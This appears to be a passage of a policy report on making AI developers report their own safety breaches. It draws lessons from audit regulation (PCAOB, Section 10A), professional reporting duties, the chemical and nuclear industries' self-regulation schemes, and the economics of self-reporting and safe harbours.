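The duty applies to every registered firm, even one that does not take part in any audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff QAs on Registration Form 3*. But the penalty for breaching it can be small. In 2019 the PCAOB fined RSM US, one of the larger American firms, $15,000 for filing late, according to Going Concern's *PCAOB Form 3*.

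A court, agency or client already knows about nearly every event on the list. A firm does not have to file a Form 3 when it privately discovers that its checks have failed, so an AI law that copied the form would not require a developer to report that it had skipped its evaluation.

A newer standard, QC 1000, comes closer by requiring audit firms, from 15 December 2026, to evaluate their quality controls once a year and report the result to the PCAOB. Like the yearly assessment in the EU's Code of Practice, this should reveal a missed evaluation, though perhaps late.

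The standard has become milder since the PCAOB first adopted it. In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that removed a requirement for an outside person to take part in the quality-control system and narrowed the duty to look for repeated deficiencies. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to check other audits for it only if it could have left the auditor with too little evidence or a wrong conclusion. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). An AI rule would also have to define when a developer must look for repeated failures, because finding one missed evaluation is a good reason to check for others.

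### The leak of inspection plans to KPMG

Inspections work better when the firm doesn't know in advance which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, did badly in its 2014 inspection, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, a serving PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG passed on further lists of audits due for inspection. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to go back over those audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

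The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had been offered the information reported it within the firm. KPMG then told the PCAOB and the SEC and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on internal training exams.

The PCAOB's formal independence did not prevent this, because its inspectors and the firms' auditors come from the same small pool of people and the firms usually pay better. An AI regulator would probably have a worse version of that problem, since few people can assess the most advanced models and most of those people work for developers. However, KPMG did report its own breach once its lawyers knew. It had strong reasons to do so, because several people inside and outside the firm knew about the breach and the regulator it reported to could withdraw its right to audit.

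### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. A second part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls and is confidential at first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the PCAOB to publish those criticisms if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months of the report.

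The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how this works. Staff expect the largest firms to send a written plan within 60 days. By the end of the twelve months, the firm must show what it has done. Staff then consider whether the firm has made a real change, whether the change addresses the criticism and is well designed, how far the firm has put it into practice, and whether it is working as intended. They make a recommendation and the board decides. A firm that disagrees with the decision has 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

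A firm can pass without having solved the problem, because the board asks whether the firm acted in good faith and made "reasonable progress". Some projects may continue past the deadline. A firm with a strong programme can pass even if later inspections find the same type of deficiency. Staff are stricter when a criticism appears in two consecutive reports, and more training and internal messages, for instance, may no longer be enough.

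CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported an early argument about the rule. William McDonough, then the PCAOB's chairman, called it "a wonderful discipline" for auditors. Campaigners for better audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's auditor) replied that the rule left companies unaware for up to a year that their auditor had serious weaknesses.

In practice the wait has sometimes been much longer. *No news is bad news*, a study of the years 2007 to 2015, found that the PCAOB released the confidential parts one to four years later than expected. The first criticisms of a Big Four firm to become public came from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte, and the PCAOB published them in October 2011. A company choosing an auditor that year would have seen an assessment of Deloitte's controls that was four years old.

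Some evidence suggests that firms have reason to fear publication. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published criticisms of smaller American firms between 2004 and 2012 and found that the number of deficiencies affected whether a firm gave up its registration. If the weakest firms leave, the quality of the remaining audits may improve. But these were small firms, for which auditing listed companies may be a sideline. A firm the size of Deloitte or a leading AI developer would be unlikely to leave the market over a bad report.

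It is harder to show that the private year makes firms improve, because criticisms stay secret when firms fix their problems, and outsiders cannot study the rule's successes. The public results were poor for a long time. After nearly twenty years of private remediation, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and again in 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The deficient audits lacked enough evidence. The PCAOB tends to choose risky audits, so the share among all audits was probably lower.

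If an AI regulator had a rule like this, it would find the missed evaluation and give the developer a year to correct its procedure. The developer would have a strong incentive to do so, and might be more open with the regulator because it could avoid bad publicity. But a rival with the same gap would not hear about the problem for at least a year, and would never hear about it if the first developer fixed it. A developer may also release several models and retire the untested one before the year is up. An AI version of the rule would need a much shorter period for dangerous faults and a way to warn other developers without naming the firm.

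### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB still exists, but with a smaller budget and a mostly new board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

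That same month the PCAOB published unusually good results for the Big Four. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they inspected in 2024 but only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate had fallen from 37% to 5% in two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article calculates that chance is very unlikely to explain the fall and that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and this time the PCAOB published no staff study explaining the improvement.

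The paper describes this as speculation. Better auditing could explain part of the fall, and firms have a legal right to contest draft findings. Outsiders cannot check, because the law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and any SEC review confidential. The same secrecy protects the twelve-month rule. This secrecy is tolerable while people trust the regulator to be strict, but once they stop, the regulator cannot easily prove them wrong.

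The PCAOB is also changing what it inspects. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. This could leave readers of the public reports with less information, because the PCAOB publishes findings about individual audits from the start but initially withholds criticisms of quality controls. In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units, including the Super Intelligence Unit, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*.

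Meanwhile, the SEC is expanding its own enforcement. Parker Poe's *SEC's New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit Enforcement* (2026) describes a new unit for technically complex accounting and auditing cases. In *The SEC's New SOX Group*, the law firm King & Spalding expects the SEC to lead some cases against auditors that it might once have left to the PCAOB. The Act has always preserved the SEC's power to act against auditors directly. A supervisor with its own powers can fill in for a weak body below it, but in this case the SEC also appointed the PCAOB's board and cut its budget.

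### When an auditor must report its client

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, deals with an auditor who comes across signs that a client has broken the law. The auditor must take the following steps:

1. Work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the company's accounts, for instance through fines.
2. Tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
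3. Wait to see whether management and the board take timely and appropriate action.
4. If they do not, report formally to the full board. This step applies only if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and the lack of action would justify a qualified audit report or the auditor's resignation.

The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must resign or give its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report to the SEC. The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports.

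This pattern would be useful for the external auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord. If such an auditor discovered the missed evaluation, it would tell the head of safety and check that the board knew. If the company then ran the evaluation and repaired the procedure, the matter would end there. If the board did nothing, the company would have one day to tell the regulator before the auditor had to. The auditor would not have to choose immediately between its client and the public, and executives would know that stalling would lead to a report.

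The law's wording would need to change to cover AI safety breaches. It applies to illegal acts, and breaking a published safety framework is not illegal everywhere. It also requires a material effect on the accounts, which would exclude most safety breaches, since a missed evaluation costs the company almost nothing. A rule for AI would need to be based on the risk of severe harm instead.

A larger weakness is that the government hears only about problems that the company refuses to fix. Congress's audit office found in 2003 that auditors of many thousands of companies had sent the SEC fewer than thirty Section 10A reports since the duty began. Enron and WorldCom both collapsed during those years. The number may be low partly because the threat of a report makes boards act in time. But auditors also have a reason not to conclude that a client has broken the law, because the client pays them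 and can replace them. The figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

For AI, legislators could keep the steps of Section 10A for lesser breaches but require a report of every serious breach, even if the company has already fixed it.

### Lawyers who report other lawyers

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on a model from the American Bar Association, a voluntary professional association. Under its Model Rule 8.3, a lawyer who knows that another lawyer has broken the rules must tell the disciplinary authority if the violation raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets a broader reporting duty in its codes of conduct.

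| | Model Rule 8.3 (US) | SRA codes (England and Wales) |
|---|---|---|
| How sure must the lawyer be? | Must know of the violation | Must reasonably believe that the facts could amount to a serious breach |
| How serious must it be? | Raises a substantial question about honesty, trustworthiness or fitness | A serious breach of the regulator's rules |
| Whose conduct? | Another lawyer's | Anyone the regulator covers, including the solicitor or firm making the report |
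| Deadline | None stated | Promptly |
| Client information | Exempt if the confidentiality rule protects it | Privileged communications remain protected |

Under a rule that applies only when a lawyer "knows" of a breach, a lawyer who strongly suspects one but avoids finding out more can usually say that he did not know. The English wording, "reasonably believes", makes that excuse harder to use and allows a report before anyone has proved a breach. It would also cover disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, since it only requires facts that *could* amount to a serious breach.

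The American exception for client information covers everything relating to the representation of a client, whatever its source. A lawyer who learns of misconduct while working on a case therefore often needs the client's consent to report it, and the client may prefer a quick settlement. AI companies could claim a similar exception for trade secrets or customer contracts, and one that wide would remove most of the duty to report.

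Nobody knows what share of misconduct lawyers report, because there is no record of the cases in which they stay silent. A committee of the American Bar Association complained in 1970 that lawyers and judges were reluctant to report colleagues, and authorities have seldom punished anyone for failing to do so. The best-known exception is James Himmel, whom the Illinois Supreme Court suspended for a year in 1988. He had not reported a lawyer who stole a client's settlement money, partly because the client had asked him not to. Reports from lawyers in Illinois rose sharply afterwards. This suggests that lawyers had mostly ignored the duty until a court enforced it, although some of the extra reports may have been trivial ones that lawyers filed to protect themselves.

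California had no general duty of this kind until August 2023. It adopted one after Tom Girardi, a famous trial lawyer, turned out to have stolen millions from his clients over many years. The state bar had received about two hundred complaints about him, so the lack of a reporting duty was only part of the problem.

### Doctors who report colleagues

The best measurements come from medicine. In a survey published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2010, Catherine DesRoches and her team asked American doctors about colleagues who were impaired, for example by alcohol or drugs, or otherwise incompetent. They sent the survey to a national sample of 2,938 doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 (64%) replied.

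Only 64% of those who answered agreed that doctors should report all such colleagues. Seventeen percent (309 people) had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital or practice, and 67% of these had reported the colleague to the relevant authority. The most common reason for not reporting, given by 19%, was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. Fifteen percent thought that nothing would happen as a result, and 12% feared retribution.

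About a third of the doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague had not reported them, although their profession's code of ethics required it. The true figure may be higher, because the doctors were describing their own conduct and those who had kept silent had less reason to return the questionnaire. In 2007, an earlier survey by some of the same researchers found that 45% of doctors who had encountered such a colleague had failed to report at least once.

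These reasons are relevant to an AI company, where an engineer who notices a missed evaluation may well assume that the safety team already knows. Naming one responsible person, as FINRA expects its firms to do, can reduce that problem. People who fear retribution need legal protection instead, and those who believe that reports achieve nothing will keep believing it until they see a regulator act on them.

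### Licensed people and unlicensed companies

Comparing AI developers with doctors and lawyers has limits. A doctor needs a personal licence to work anywhere, and a regulator can take it away. A doctor also keeps the duty to report when changing employers, whereas an AI safety commitment belongs to a company. The engineer in the invented case has no licence to lose and no legal duty to speak up. Some people have proposed licences for AI safety officers, which would change that.

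A survey of individuals also can't show how a company will behave when it has to report itself. The company has more to lose than a doctor who reports a colleague, and it can ask its lawyers whether the event really meets the definition.

Hospitals are a closer comparison. Since 1990 American hospitals have had to report to a federal data bank when they restrict a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of poor care or misconduct. By the end of 2007 almost half of them had never filed a report, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Some were small and may have had no cases. But the group also found that some hospitals kept restrictions to 30 days or less, so they did not have to report them.

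In England, both law firms and individual solicitors have a duty to report serious breaches. Each firm must also appoint a compliance officer, approved by the SRA, who is personally responsible for ensuring that the firm reports its own breaches promptly. Other solicitors can fulfil their duty by telling this officer, on the understanding that the officer will pass the matter on. An AI developer could appoint such an officer without its engineers having to be licensed. Engineers would then know whom to tell about a breach, and the officer could not assume that someone else was dealing with it. The officer would still be employed by the company, though, and would need protection from dismissal. A regulator would also need the power to penalise the officer personally for staying silent.

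## What happened in industries where membership was voluntary?

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each responded to a disaster by setting up a scheme to police their own safety. No law required companies to join. Members of the chemical scheme cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, though they may have had fewer serious accidents. Every company that ran a nuclear reactor joined the nuclear scheme, and the scheme's main historian credits it with making reactors safer. The two schemes differed most in what could happen to a member that ignored the rules.

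### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

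Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. A company could still avoid the programme by staying out of the association.

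Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 practices. One principle was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public. But the codes mostly described activities and set no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper.

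Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could agree to punish one another. The association relied on meetings where leading companies could embarrass slower ones, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

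A developer in a scheme like this could truthfully report that it had a procedure for evaluating new models without mentioning that it had not followed the procedure for six weeks.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type. They could do this only because the law required both members and non-members to report. Nobody could run the same test on AI developers today, because no law requires them all to publish comparable safety figures.

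The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than similar companies. This is a sign of *adverse selection*, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable members because they gain the most from looking respectable.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 on a scale where companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that hadn't joined.

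The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared with itself over time. This method can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the study. The results are therefore good evidence that members didn't improve faster than non-members, but only weak evidence that they did worse.

### How selection can mislead

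If companies with old, dirty plants were more likely to join, their plants might have improved slowly with or without the programme, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would understate the programme's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect if companies that already planned to clean up were more likely to join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, keeping the programme's promises becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then belongs to a member company for a reason unrelated to that plant. The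 method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that also helps it clean up in Louisiana.

The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect would cancel roughly four years of progress. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and a different measure, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

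The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, show that members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for which companies joined, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

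That figure implies that members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. This is possible, since members tended to run more hazardous plants, but 304 accidents are limited evidence for such a large difference. The estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership probably did prevent some accidents, though far fewer than the headline figure suggests.

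Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs a company. Accidents raise its insurance and legal bills, and managers can prevent many by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. An AI developer benefits from keeping its agents from damaging its own systems. But if it reports a missed evaluation so that a rival can look for the same gap, most of the benefit goes to the rival, which makes reporting more like cutting pollution.

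### What outside certification changed

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry's representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes. The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

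Economists have since compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

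These results can't rule out a small improvement. The programme also had less left to add, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

But the auditors' task may also explain the disappointing results. They certify that a company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. The AI companies that signed the White House accord could get similar audits. An auditor who certified that a developer had an evaluation procedure could pass the developer in the invented case. To find the missed evaluation, the auditor would have to take a list of the models in use and ask for each one's results.

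### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

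The companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other power companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, reads records and gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO also collects its members' reports of faults and mistakes, works out which ones could happen elsewhere and tells the other plants what to change. At the next inspection, the team checks whether the plant has made the most important changes.

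INPO can't fine anyone or close a reactor. Its grades are confidential, but they matter because once a year it gathers its members' chief executives and shows them how every plant scored. An executive whose plant did badly has to sit among people who know that an accident there could turn the public against their reactors too. The main history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk.

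The companies also depend on each other financially. Federal rules require a reactor's owner to carry about $1 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the plant after an accident. The power companies jointly own the main insurer, which requires its customers to belong to INPO, and a bad INPO grade can raise their premiums. If the public's claims after an accident exceed the plant's own liability cover, federal law makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute. A company can legally leave INPO, but it would have to explain why to its insurer, the other owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

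INPO's effect is hard to measure. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after it began, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Because every company joined, researchers have no non-members to compare members with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

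### Peach Bottom

In Rees's account, INPO found serious weaknesses in how the Philadelphia Electric Company ran its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and repeatedly warned the company's senior managers during the 1980s. The managers made promises, but the plant didn't improve much. Chief executives at other companies knew about the poor grades, but their disapproval had little effect either.

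The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors stationed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but it learned from a tip in March 1987 that operators were sleeping in the control room. Within days it ordered the company to shut the plant down. Investigators found that operators had also played video games and read magazines on duty, and that supervisors had tolerated it.

The company then drew up a recovery plan that dealt mainly with the plant's operators and managers. But in January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed the company's top management. Within a few months the company's chief executive and its president had both left. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that year and let the first of the two reactors restart in 1989.

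INPO had identified the problem years before the NRC acted, so its inspections worked better than its private pressure. The company found INPO's criticism much harder to ignore once the plant was closed, because it was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The case also shows a risk of keeping grades confidential. For several years, the people living near Peach Bottom didn't know that the industry's own inspectors considered the plant badly run. If INPO had had to tell the NRC after, say, two poor grades in a row, the agency might have stepped in earlier.

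### Who hears about what

A power company sends different reports to the NRC and to INPO.

| | Report to the NRC | Report to INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company reports | The law requires it | Members have agreed to |
| What it reports | Emergencies, failures of safety systems, breaches of the limits in its licence | Faults and mistakes that other plants could learn from, including minor ones |
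| When | Within 1 to 8 hours if urgent; a written report within 60 days | As part of normal operations |
| Who can normally read it | The public | INPO and its members |
| What may follow | Inspection, a fine or a shutdown | Advice to every plant, and a check at the next inspection |

This division partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern that companies will share less with each other if anything they say can trigger a legal report. The NRC's list determines what a nuclear company must report, regardless of what the company tells INPO, and minor mistakes can go to INPO alone.

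INPO can also pass its findings to the NRC. King and Lenox write that it has twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant, after which the NRC did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A court has allowed the NRC to withhold voluntarily submitted INPO reports from the public.

The NRC's rules cover a close equivalent of the missed evaluation. A reactor's licence requires regular tests of safety equipment, and skipping one is a breach. But the company doesn't have to send the NRC a written report if it ran the test late and the equipment passed. An AI law with the same exception would excuse the developer in the invented case from reporting as soon as its late evaluation gave a reassuring result. The exception does less damage in nuclear power because the NRC's inspectors work at the plant and can read its internal records of late tests.

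### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

King and Lenox say INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care struggled because it had fewer members, they competed less, and a regulator could punish the ones that didn't cooperate. They also cite the insurance arrangements and the fear of sharing the blame for an accident.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. Only six signed the White House accord, whereas Responsible Care had about 160 members by 1996, with well over a thousand chemical companies outside it. But a new AI developer can start training models without anyone's permission, while a nuclear plant needs a licence to open. A study of the chemical industry for Australia's Criminology Research Council concluded that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on forcing the few free riders to comply.

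AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records within days, and the White House sought promises from the leading companies as a group. Shared blame gives companies a reason to found a scheme but doesn't guarantee that it will make them safer. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members therefore got some protection from each other's accidents in years when, according to the pollution studies, they weren't cleaning up any faster. Developers can also advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, so another company's incident may win them customers even if it also brings them under suspicion.

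The biggest gap in AI is the lack of a strong regulator to back up an industry body. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective schemes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The United States doesn't license frontier models, so no agency could shut down a careless developer's work as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. California's maximum fine is small for companies of this size. The European Commission comes closer to having that kind of power, since it can impose much larger fines and demand that a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. An AI industry body that wanted a regulator behind it would have to rely mainly on the Commission, which has less power over a model that only the developer's own staff use.

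Insurance would be easier to copy. Developers could set up a mutual insurer without waiting for Congress, and each would then have a financial reason to care whether the others had skipped an evaluation. The insurer would have to set premiums with almost no history of large claims, but nuclear insurers had the same problem. More seriously, no AI safety law in force in California or the EU requires developers to insure against a catastrophe, so a developer that disliked its grade could cancel its policy, which a reactor owner can't do without finding another insurer.

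Rivalry may be the hardest condition to change. When INPO began, most American power companies sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state officials set. They could usually recover the cost of safety improvements from their customers, and they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival could learn about models months before their release. A developer might tell its competitors that a check had failed, but it is unlikely to let their engineers spend two weeks in its offices finding out why. An AI body would therefore need its own inspectors, with limits on when they could go to work for a member.

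## When does a developer have reason to report its own breach?

A developer that discovers it has skipped a promised evaluation can tell the regulator or keep quiet. Its choice depends on how likely it is to be caught, how heavy the penalty would be, and how much an admission would cost in lawsuits and lost customers. Economists worked out the basic calculation in the 1990s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that report themselves for about as long, and its experience fits the theory fairly well, since leniency mostly persuades companies that already expect to be caught.

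### The basic calculation

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered someone who has broken a rule and can either admit it or stay silent. The choice depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the authority discovers the violation if the violator stays silent.
- *s* is the penalty in that case.
- *r* is the penalty for a violator who reports.

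Silence costs *p* × *s* on average, so the violator has reason to report if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Suppose California could fine the developer $1 million for the missed evaluation and has a 10% chance of finding out about it. Silence then costs the developer $100,000 on average, so it will report only if the penalty for reporting is $100,000 or less. The state would have to forgive at least 90% of the fine. In general, if the fine is *s* and the chance of detection is *p*, the discount has to be at least *s* × (1 − *p*), so it must be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small.

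If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, breaking the rule costs as much on average as it did without the discount, so leniency doesn't encourage violations. The authority also saves money because it doesn't need to investigate people who have confessed. But it must keep investigating everybody else, because otherwise *p* would fall to zero and nobody would have a reason to confess and pay even a small fine.

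### Adding the cost of publicity

For an AI company, the fine may be the smallest part of the bill. The calculation needs two more costs: *D*, what the company loses through publicity, lawsuits and lawyers' fees if it reports its own breach, and *L*, what it loses in the same ways if somebody else exposes the breach. Reporting is then worthwhile if

*r* + *D* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *L*)

Suppose a public confession would cost the developer $2 million, and exposure by someone else would cost $5 million because customers would also learn that it had hidden the breach. A confidential report would cost only $200,000 in staff and lawyers' time. The $1 million fine is California's actual maximum, but these other figures are invented.

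A *safe harbour* is a promise to reduce or waive the penalty for a firm that reports its own breach and meets stated conditions. The table shows what the developer would do with and without a safe harbour that waives the whole fine.

| Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Public report, full fine (costs $3 million) | Public report, no fine (costs $2 million) | Confidential report, full fine (costs $1.2 million) | Confidential report, no fine (costs $0.2 million) |
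|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.12 million | Stays silent | Stays silent | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 10% | $0.6 million | Stays silent | Stays silent | Stays silent | Reports |
| 40% | $2.4 million | Stays silent | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| 60% | $3.6 million | Reports | Reports | Reports | Reports |

If reports are public, the safe harbour changes the developer's decision only when the chance of detection is between a third and a half. Below a third, the developer stays silent even if the state waives every penalty, because reporting would still bring bad publicity. Above a half, the developer would report even without the safe harbour.

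The cost of being exposed matters as much as the cost of confessing. If customers reacted equally badly to exposure and confession, so that each cost the developer $2 million, it would report publicly under the safe harbour only if the chance of detection was at least two thirds. The developer needs to believe that people will treat it better for having come forward.

A legal duty to report also strengthens the incentive to report, because hiding the breach becomes a second offence. If the original example included a $4 million penalty for concealment, the developer would report publicly under the safe harbour once the chance of detection reached 20%.

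A safe harbour gives a developer more reason to report when the fine is large. Suppose the European Commission could fine the developer $100 million and had a 10% chance of finding out. Silence would cost $10.5 million on average, so the developer would confess publicly, at a cost of $2 million, if that removed the fine. Without the safe harbour, it would stay silent. California can offer a big company much less, because it can waive at most $1 million.

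### When leniency is too generous

A safe harbour can also make it cheaper to break the rules. Suppose the evaluation would have cost $300,000 in staff time and delay. If the developer can skip it, report confidentially and pay no fine, its total cost is $200,000. Skipping the evaluation on purpose would save it $100,000.

A smaller discount would avoid this. If the regulator charged a developer $250,000 when it reported, skipping the evaluation and then reporting would cost $450,000, which is more than the evaluation itself. Staying silent would cost $600,000 at a 10% chance of detection, so a developer that had missed the evaluation by accident would still report.

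Leniency for developers that report their own breaches could make them careless, because a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to pay for a second check on its procedures. This is more likely than a manager planning a breach and a confession together. A regulator could limit the risk by refusing leniency for deliberate or repeated breaches. It would need enough information to recognise them, which is a reason to require a full account of what happened before promising leniency.

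### Early repair and late confessions

Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that self-reporting can reduce harm, because people can start cleaning up a toxic spill sooner if they know about it. Robert Innes developed this idea in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999). In his model, violators who report also repair the damage, while those who stay silent repair it only if the authority catches them. Early repair therefore gives society another reason to encourage self-reporting, besides saving money on investigations.

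The benefit of reporting is greatest when a problem gets worse over time. An untested model that staff use for another six months creates more risk than one they stop using tomorrow. Quickly running the missing evaluation in secret would not show whether the model had already done damage. Finding out would mean searching the records, and managers who want to keep the breach secret may be reluctant to involve many people in that search.

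Leniency can also tempt companies to wait. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, studied violators who learn more about their chance of being caught after the violation and can then decide whether to report themselves. A developer might say nothing for months and confess only when a journalist calls or an engineer resigns. If the safe harbour still applies in full, the regulator reduces the penalty in exchange for information it was about to get anyway.

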